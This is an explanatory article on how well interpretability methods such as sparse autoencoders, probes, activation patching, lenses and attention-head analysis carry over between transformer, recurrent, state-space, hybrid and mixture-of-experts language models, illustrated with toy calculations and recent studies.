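# Portability of interpretability methods across neural network architectures

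## Neural network architectures and the methods used to read them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, come from training on data. Engineers choose the architecture, the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and how information moves between them. Training determines what the network computes within that plan. Interpretability research tries to find out what that is by examining the inside of the trained network as well as its outputs.

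Researchers developed most interpretability methods on one architecture at a time, first on image classifiers and later on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the field now mainly studies transformers, whose modular, additive structure makes them easier to analyse. But a method that relies on this structure may give poor results, or none, on a network with a different one. Portability is the degree to which a method built for one architecture gives correct results on another.

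### Five ways to process an input

A convolutional network, the classic image classifier, takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the patch of pixels beneath it by a pattern of weights and adds up the products, producing a new grid with high values where the patch resembles the pattern. For a photograph of a car, the first layer's grids typically have high values along edges. The next layer slides its own filters over those grids and responds to combinations of edges, such as curves. Later layers may respond to wheels and windows, and the last layer converts the resulting values into a score for each category. At each step, the current layer's grids hold the information about the photograph, and none of it carries over to the next photograph.

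Language models have a different problem, because text arrives in order and early words matter later. Take the fragment "The apples in the box" and the task of predicting the next word. "Are" would be right and "is" wrong, although the nearest noun is singular, so something about the second word has to reach the fifth. (Models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word counts as one token.)

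A transformer keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers, for each of the five positions. The vector starts out as a representation of the word itself, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. The running total is the residual stream. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention head at "box" computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position so far, and the softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose "apples" gets a weight of 0.8. The head then adds to the stream at "box" a blend that consists mostly of the value vector from "apples". If that vector carries the information that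 the subject is plural, the last position now has what it needs for "are". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network inside the layer, transforms each position's vector separately.

As a transformer generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in a key-value cache, which keeps each token separately available. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons needed to process a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length.

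A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and carries a single memory of fixed size, the recurrent state. At each step it combines the old state with the new word's vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce the next state. In the phrase "the apples in the box", the state has to encode a plural subject after "apples" and keep that information through the updates for "in", "the" and "box", because the network cannot go back to the earlier word.

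State-space models carry a recurrent state too, but update it by a linear rule. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the basic form as

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad r_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the state and $r_t$ is the layer's readout. $A$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B$ sets what the new token adds to it, and $C$ sets what the layer reads from it. If the state is a single number, $A = 0.9$, and a plural noun adds 1 while every other word adds 0, then the state is 1 after "apples" and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ after "box", three words later. The plural signal is weaker, but a later layer could still detect it. Because the rule is linear, hardware can process a whole training sequence in parallel. In Mamba, a prominent state-space model for language, the current token also adjusts how much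 the layer keeps, writes and reads.

State-space layers in language models usually add their readout to a residual stream, as transformer layers do. Such a model carries information from layer to layer in the residual stream and from token to token in the state. Linear attention, of which Gated DeltaNet is a common version, also compresses information from earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

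A mixture-of-experts model carries context in the same way as the architecture it is built on, but replaces the single MLP in a layer with many parallel MLPs, called experts. At each position, a small router scores the experts and sends the vector to a few of them. It might send "apples" to experts 3 and 17 and "box" to experts 17 and 40, so the parameters that act on the two words are partly different. These models therefore have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the much smaller number active for any one token.

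### The designs in use in 2026

The portability of interpretability methods matters because many language models in use are not plain transformers. Tan and colleagues classified the publicly documented designs of 58 model releases by how they handle context. Hybrids made up none of the six releases from 2022–2023, nine of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to September 22). Their definition of "hybrid" is broad and includes models that merely alternate attention over the whole text with attention over a short window. The term more commonly refers to models that combine softmax attention with recurrent or linear-attention layers. By this narrower definition, five of the eleven leading open-weight models they compared are hybrids. Ten of the eleven activate only a fraction of their parameters per token. All eleven retain some form of attention, so none is purely recurrent.

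Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, has all of these components. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes a mixture-of-experts model that combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. Qwen's model card lists fifteen repeats of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, with a mixture-of-experts block after each layer. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in 2025, has hybrid versions with an even smaller share of attention layers. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* reports that these versions have nine Mamba-2 blocks for every transformer block and can cut the memory needed for long inputs and many simultaneous sessions by over 70% compared with conventional transformers.

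Developers sometimes return to earlier designs, so it isn't safe to assume that any of these architectures is final. For Granite 4.1, IBM went back to a dense transformer, with attention throughout and no experts, according to *Granite 4.1 LLMs*. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* reports that the new 8-billion-parameter model consistently matches or beats the 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the 4.0 series.

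| Model | Total parameters (active per token) | How the layers carry past context | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | three recurrent layers per attention layer | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | three recurrent layers per attention layer | Tan and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | attention in every layer | Tan and colleagues |
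| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | 45 recurrent layers, 15 attention layers | Qwen |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 32 billion (9 billion) | nine recurrent layers per attention layer | Soule and Bergmann |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 8 billion (all) | attention in every layer | IBM Research |

Plotting attention patterns is one of the oldest ways to study a transformer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examines two Granite 4.0 models in which only 4 of the 40 layers have attention patterns to plot.

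### Neurons, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at a given layer for a given input. In Qwen3.5-397B, the activation in the residual stream at the word "box" is a list of 4,096 numbers. Nearly all the methods below start from activations.

A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its output is one number. Early researchers examined neurons one by one, by hand. According to Barez and colleagues, they found individual neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotations or the length of the current line. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as plural nouns and French text. The definition in Barez and colleagues also requires that changing the neuron's value affect the network's behaviour on each of these things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open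 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are polysemantic too and that whole layers seem too coarse a unit, so networks apparently don't represent things in the parts that engineers build them from.

The usual replacement is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers mostly treat a feature as a direction in activation space. In a toy network with only two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might stand for "this text is French". Multiplying an activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the products measures how strongly the activation expresses the feature. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, while (−0.8, 0.6) gives 0. Barez and colleagues review counterexamples to the assumption that features are directions, including features that extend over several dimensions, and judge the assumption a useful approximation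 that holds in some settings.

A network can represent more features as directions than as single neurons, because there can be more directions than dimensions. Suppose the same toy network represents "plural" as (1, 0), "container" as (0, 1) and "French" as (0.6, 0.8). It now has three features in two dimensions, which is called superposition. Each neuron takes part in two features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The drawback is that features interfere with each other. French text at strength 2 produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), which also scores 1.2 on the plural direction even if the text contains no plural. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so interference stays small as long as few features are active together.

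Superposition would explain why polysemantic neurons are so common, but nobody has established that it causes them in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. They add that the standard tool for separating features can return interpretable features even without superposition, so its success is weaker evidence of superposition than it might seem.

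### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

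ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, one direction per feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes using many features at once. The penalty uses this sum because a count of active features, though more direct, changes in jumps and so has no slope for training to follow. The decoder's columns usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every column.

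The toy network illustrates the effect of the penalty. Its three directions serve as the dictionary, the biases are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. One perfect reconstruction of the activation (1.2, 1.6) uses "plural" at 1.2 and "container" at 1.6, with a penalty of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Another uses only "French" at 2, with a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. Training favours the second because its penalty is smaller.

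The penalty also pulls the strength of "French" below its true value, a side effect known as shrinkage. If the strength drops to 1.95, the reconstruction becomes (1.17, 1.56), the squared error rises to 0.0025 and the penalty falls to 0.195. The total therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.1975.

Top-k autoencoders avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder's weights are the same three directions, the activation (1.2, 1.6) scores 1.2 for "plural", 1.6 for "container" and 2.0 for "French". With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only "French", and the reconstruction is exact. Barez and colleagues report that $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150, and that a dictionary for a model's middle layers is often four to eight times as large as the activation. A dictionary eight times as large as a 4,096-number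 activation has 32,768 features, almost all of them zero for any given token.

In the toy example, the word "box" in "The apples in the box" could produce "plural" at 1.2 and "container" at 1.6, which add up to the same activation, and the autoencoder would wrongly attribute it to "French". Exact coincidences become rare with more dimensions and more active features allowed, but the output still depends on the assumption that the simplest combination of features is the true one. The dictionary also has no labels, so people, or increasingly other language models, look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and propose a name for it.

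### Probes, interventions and circuits

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the property from activations. To look for grammatical number, one could collect one layer's activations at the last word of a few thousand fragments like "The apples in the box", label each fragment by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fit a logistic regression. High accuracy on new fragments means the information is present at that layer, but finding out whether the network uses it requires interfering with the computation.

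Ablation is the crudest way to intervene on a network. Researchers replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average value, and check what the network can no longer do. Zeng and colleagues did this in a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Their prompts contained a small dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. Zeroing the output of the first three recurrent layers reduced accuracy from 1.00 to almost nothing, so those layers are necessary for the task. Zeroing a later group of recurrent layers left accuracy at 1.00.

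The later group steers the lookup, but ablation did not reveal this because attention layers further up recovered the right answer. Activation patching did reveal it, by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see whether the output changes. Zeng and colleagues took the later group's output at the final position of a prompt that asked about "banana" and inserted it into a prompt that asked about "ginger". In 99% of such pairs, the model then gave the value for "banana".

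The effect of a patch is the difference that it makes to some score $M$ computed from the output:

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

In the apples example, $M$ could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". $M$ might be 3 in the original run and fall to −1 when the activation at the second word is replaced with the one from a run on "The apple in the box". The effect would then be 4, enough to flip the prediction. The same formula measures the effect of an ablation when the replacement is zeros or averages.

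A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. A common method is to subtract the average activation over one set of inputs from the average over a contrasting set. Subtracting the average for singular fragments from the average for plural ones would give a plural vector, and adding it during a run on "The apple in the box" should make "are" more likely. The best-known examples concern behaviour more than grammar. For instance, a single direction in the residual stream can make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Barez and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, since other structures with the same effect may exist.

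Researchers often intervene on single components as a step towards finding a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, it predicts C after A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds a record that B came before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the score for C as the next token.

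In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour, but larger models are more complicated. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate it to see whether the behaviour disappears, then ablate everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. Few small circuits pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, partly because large networks tend to have several redundant routes to the same output.

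## What can carry over: concepts, procedures, trained tools and findings

Someone who asks whether sparse autoencoders work on Mamba could mean four things: whether Mamba has features at all, whether an autoencoder trained on Mamba's activations finds them, whether an autoencoder trained on a transformer can read Mamba's activations, or whether Mamba's features are the same as the transformer's. Barez and colleagues put the general question in terms of concepts, tools and findings. But "tools" can mean either a recipe or something made by following it, and these fare differently when the network changes. It is clearer to separate them:

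- A concept is an idea of what to look for, such as features or circuits.
- A procedure is a recipe, such as training a sparse autoencoder or patching an activation.
- A trained tool is the product of applying a recipe to one particular network, such as a dictionary for one layer of one model. Software libraries written around one architecture belong here too, because a new architecture means rebuilding them.
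- A finding is a claim about what a network does, for example that a certain attention head copies information about each token to the next position.

### Cases where they come apart

The tuned lens is a set of small learned maps, one per layer, that convert an activation into a guess at the next token. Researchers use it to see how a prediction changes from layer to layer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) followed the transformer procedure as closely as possible on three Mamba models and on RWKV, another recurrent language model. The procedure carried over, but they had to train new lenses for every model. Some of the readings also changed. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returns the input token because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score its predictions. This design choice is unrelated to recurrence, and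 some transformers share it.

A finding can change even when the concept and the procedure both carry over. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model. In their prompts, three friends go somewhere, two of them give a present, and the model has to name the third as the recipient. A transformer would have to move the names between positions with attention heads, which Mamba lacks. By patching and ablating, they traced much of the computation to layer 39. They found that a short convolution in that layer, which mixes each position with the three before it, shifts the information about each name one position forward, but they don't know why.

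The same experiments did not settle whether Mamba's first layer joins tokens that belong to the same word, as researchers suspect a transformer's first layer does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched for the smallest sets of layers that had to move information between positions, and 82% of those sets left out Mamba's first layer. But every name in their prompts was a single token, so the model had no names to join up.

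Findings can also outlast trained tools: researchers have matched features between Mamba and transformers, using a separate dictionary for each.

### Rebuilding the software

TransformerLens, a library created by Neel Nanda, provides hooks, which are named points in a model where a researcher's code can read or replace an activation. Its original design had one general implementation of a transformer, and the developers mapped every supported model into it, so an experiment written once ran on all of them. However, according to the TransformerLens migration guide, each new architecture's computation had to be rewritten inside the library, and any divergence from the original could introduce bugs.

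Mixture-of-experts models made small divergences worse. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny numerical error can make the router choose a different expert, which increases the error in the output.

TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the original model and wraps it in an adapter that translates the names of the model's parts into a common set. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 came with support for 48 architectures.

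Before that, Phylliida had adapted the library for Mamba in *Mamba Lens*. Users load and patch a model much as they would a transformer, but adapting the library took more than renaming components. Mamba's original code packs several weight matrices into one, so Phylliida split them to give each quantity its own hook. Other hooks have no transformer counterpart, including those for the convolution and for the recurrent state after each token.

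Patching a recurrent state differs somewhat from patching a transformer's residual stream. Each recurrent state depends on the one before it, so replacing the state after the fifth token also changes every later state in that layer. Replacing the residual-stream vector at the fifth token doesn't change the vectors at other positions in that layer.

TransformerLens now has its own Mamba adapters, labeled experimental, which reproduce the original model's output exactly. For Mamba-2, the library can also compute a matrix that can be compared with a transformer's attention pattern. But its standard benchmark suite still leaves out state-space models because, the documentation says, the suite has "transformer-shaped assumptions".

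### Three tests for a procedure

When a procedure is applied to a new architecture, it should run, and its results should look meaningful and be correct. Good software can only make sure that it runs. When researchers applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, the methods ran and produced results that looked meaningful but were not correct.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much can be inferred from features that look meaningful. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, which are openly available transformers, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of the features, and scored each label by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature.

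In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. Even without training, a transformer processes two occurrences of "apples" similarly, which is enough for an autoencoder to find an "apples" feature. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may even be describing the random network faithfully.

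The trained and random models did differ in how their features changed with depth. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but stayed tied to one token or a few in the random ones. So when an autoencoder produces neatly labelled features on a new architecture, researchers should compare them with features from a copy of the model with random weights before concluding that the procedure works there.

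Correctness is easiest to check on artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made activations of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result and measured explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

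Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder scored about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. Top-k autoencoders recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when every feature was equally common. The same procedure can therefore recover nearly all the true features or fewer than half, depending on the statistics of the activations, which may well differ between architectures.

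Researchers don't have a list of a real network's true features, so they have to test proposed features by intervening on the network. Barez and colleagues suggest checking a feature for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. For a "plural" feature, removing it should stop the model from preferring "are" after "The apples in the box", adding it to a singular sentence should make the model produce "are", and neither change should affect anything unrelated to number.

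Interventions can also show that a procedure returns plausible but wrong numbers. Attribution patching saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running each one. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the independent researcher Jordan McCann used it to estimate the effect of ablating each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, the smallest model that Heap and colleagues used. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.05. Six layers are a small sample, but Pythia-70m is an ordinary transformer, the kind of network researchers developed the method for.

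### One dictionary, several copies of a transformer

McCann's main experiment concerns trained tools. It used nine versions of Pythia-70m with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. McCann trained an autoencoder on one version and applied it to the activations of the others. From the third layer's output onwards, it did worse on average than guessing the mean. McCann then applied a single rotation to each model's activations, and the same autoencoder worked again. Tiny transformers trained to match brackets gave a similar result.

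| Networks compared | EV without rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket-matching transformers, different seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| One Pythia-70m, early and late in training | −0.86 | 0.73 |

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose network A represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "container" as (0, 1), and its dictionary consists of these two directions. Network B performs the same task with both directions turned by about 127 degrees, so that "plural" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "container" is (−0.8, −0.6). B works just as well because its later layers use the turned directions.

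A plural at strength 2 gives B the activation (−1.2, 1.6). A's encoder computes −1.2 for "plural", which ReLU sets to zero, and 1.6 for "container", so only the wrong feature is active. A container at strength 2 gives (−1.6, −1.2). Both scores are negative, so neither feature is active. If the two cases are equally common, the average squared error is (1.44 + 4)/2 = 2.72. Using the mean activation as the prediction would give an error of 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 2.72/2 = −0.36. Rotating B's activations back by the same angle gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which A's dictionary reconstructs perfectly.

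To find the rotation for real models, McCann ran the same text through both and solved

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert H_B\, O - H_A \rVert_F$$

Matching rows of $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the two models' activations at the same token, with the mean subtracted. The search covers only orthogonal matrices $O$, which preserve lengths and angles. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The rotations McCann found were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

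This is good evidence that a dictionary is tied to the coordinates of the network it came from, but weaker evidence that the networks share features. After rotation, a given dictionary entry's strengths in two Pythia models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so an entry labelled "plural" in one model may respond to something else in the other. High reconstruction scores don't establish that the features are shared either, because a rotation that only lined up the overall shape of the two sets of activations could also score highly. In the bracket-matching models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98.

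Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model, at least 99% of the dictionary directions in the middle layers had a close match in the other models' dictionaries. McCann attributes this to the decoders aligning while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But if one network's features were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, the decoder directions would also be rotated, and few should match.

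Dictionaries trained on different networks may match because their autoencoders started from the same random values, whatever the networks have learned. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay close to where they begin. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries trained from different starting values on the same part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

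All of McCann's comparisons are between networks of the same architecture and width, and the largest network has about 70 million parameters. In an online account of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says that finding a pair of large open models for which rotation failed to improve reconstruction would refute the idea. The small-scale result still matters for tests of portability. If a transformer's dictionary fails on Mamba, the architecture may not be the cause, because the dictionary might also have failed on a separately trained copy of the transformer, so a fair test needs such a copy as a control.

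Steering vectors had a similar problem. Three vectors made on one Pythia model disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original's. McCann recommends rotating them as well and expects this to help, but has not yet tested it.

Shared training history seems to help a trained tool work on a second model. McCann cites earlier work in which autoencoders moved between a base model and its chat version with only light retraining. The two checkpoints in the table's last row also needed a smaller rotation than two separately trained models did, although this is one comparison at one layer.

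A rotation can't connect networks of different widths, because it can't turn a list of 512 numbers into a list of 1,024. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues used affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. They mapped a larger model's activations down to a smaller model's width, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. The transferred autoencoder performed poorly, partly because it could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It was more useful as a starting point for training a new one, which saved some computation compared with training from scratch.

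## What each method assumes about the architecture

Each interpretability method relies on some property of the architecture and fails or misleads where that property is missing. Activation patching relies on very few such properties, while attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, rely on nearly all the properties that make a transformer easy to analyse.

### Patching, probes and dictionaries

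Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run with an activation from another, then recomputes everything that depends on it. This is possible in any neural network, but the two runs also need comparable sites. "The apples in the box" and "The apple in the box" line up word for word, with the subject second in both. In "The ripe apples in the box", the second word is "ripe", so patching position by position would pair an adjective with a noun.

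Even with matching sites, the result can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer of a mixture-of-experts model may change which experts the routers select in later layers. If a patch lowers the model's preference for "are" by 4, that number correctly measures the total effect, but some of the drop may come from the patched information itself and some from sending the token through different parameters. One could separate the two by recording the expert choices from the original run and forcing the patched run to use them.

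Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need activation vectors, which every network has. They also assume that features are roughly linear, which no architecture guarantees. For example, a network might represent whether the subject is plural on one neuron and whether the verb is plural on another. Subject and verb then agree at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and disagree at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the two cases, so a linear probe for agreement fails even though the activations determine the answer. A probe with a hidden layer would succeed, but it might be computing agreement itself from two separate facts. Researchers have found representations in some recurrent networks that linear probes miss.

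A researcher also has to choose which vectors to read. In a hybrid model, the information that a sentence's subject is plural may be in a recurrent state at one point and in the residual stream at another, and a probe trained on only one of them can miss it. Sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few features are active at once.

### Neurons and the privileged basis

Studying single neurons makes sense only if the network treats them differently from other directions. An activation space has a privileged basis if something in the architecture singles out its coordinate axes. The usual cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). ReLU's effect therefore depends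 on the choice of axes, so training may align features with individual neurons.

The residual stream of a transformer has no such nonlinearity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This would explain why McCann needed rotations to match separately trained Pythia models. It also means that individual numbers in the stream need not stand for anything in particular. The layers of ResNets, which are image classifiers, also add to a running total, but Elhage and colleagues note that ResNets apply nonlinear functions to that total, which gives it a privileged basis.

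The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its axes don't have to be special, but training can still make some of them stand out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that two dimensions introduced at layer 4 of Pythia 12B had so much variance that they dominated comparisons between layers.

Inside the MLP, the axes do matter, though the neurons of many current language models are more complicated than ReLU units. In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ computes two weighted sums of the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and outputs

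$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When $g_i$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\right]$$

A strongly positive output therefore needs a large $u_i + g_i$, and a strongly negative one needs a large difference between $u_i$ and $g_i$. Because these are two different directions in the input, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each neuron as two features, or half-neurons, one for each sign of the output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of these half-neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but weaker activations were less consistent.

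Feature visualization, which gradually adjusts a picture until it excites a neuron as much as possible, also needs inputs that can vary continuously, as pixels can but words can't.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped early. It takes the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for every token, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. For this to make sense, early and late activations have to be versions of the same vector, as they are when each layer adds to a shared stream:

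$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

$F_\ell$ is whatever layer $\ell$ adds. Applying this rule repeatedly up to the last layer $L$ gives the token scores, or logits:

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ computes one score per token. The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

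$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, the lenses need only pre-norm residual blocks, in which each layer normalizes its own input but not the residual stream itself. They don't require attention, so the tuned lens could work on Mamba and RWKV, which have such blocks.

The original transformer normalized after the addition instead:

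$$h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)]$$

Suppose the stream is (2, 0), where the first number represents "plural", and a layer adds (0, 2). In a pre-norm model the result is (2, 2), and the plural signal is still 2. If a post-norm model then rescales the vector to length 2, the result is (1.41, 1.41), so an unrelated update has weakened the plural signal. Every later layer rescales the vector again, so how much of an early activation survives to the output depends on the updates that the lens leaves out. The same paper says it is unclear whether one can read post-norm models this way, and adds that almost all recent transformers are pre-norm.

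The logit lens can fail even in models whose layers share a stream. Belrose and colleagues found that in two transformers, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its average prediction over many texts differed from the model's own average by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

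One likely cause is that the later updates aren't zero on average. Suppose they add 0.8 to the score for "are" on every input. An early activation that scores 0.5 for "are" and 1.0 for "is" then reads as "is", although the model will end up predicting "are". Another cause is drift, in which the network represents the same feature differently from layer to layer. The learned maps of the tuned lens correct for both:

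$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average missing update, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained the maps to match the model's own final predictions rather than the correct next tokens, so that training would not push the lens to learn more than the model had. The maps are only partly specific to the network they were trained on. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

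### Attention heads

Attention-head analysis needs a more specific structure. In matrix form, a head's query, key and value vectors are

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector at position $i$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

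The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, so the single matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends. With $A_{ij}$ for the softmax weights and $W_O$ for the head's output matrix, the head adds this to the stream:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

$W_{OV}$ determines what information an attention head moves. The head is nonlinear only in how it computes its attention weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose running the model once to record the attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen, so that the head is a linear function of its input in the second run.

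Suppose an attention head at "box" attends to "apples", with a score of 1.39, and "the", with a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the value from "apples" carries a plural signal of 1 and the value from "the" carries none, the head writes a plural signal of 0.8. If the attention pattern (the set of weights) is frozen, doubling the vector at "apples" doubles this signal to 1.6. In the real model, doubling the vector would also double the score, which would raise the weight to 0.94 and the signal to 1.88. Frozen patterns therefore show what information a head moves, but not how the pattern depends on the input.

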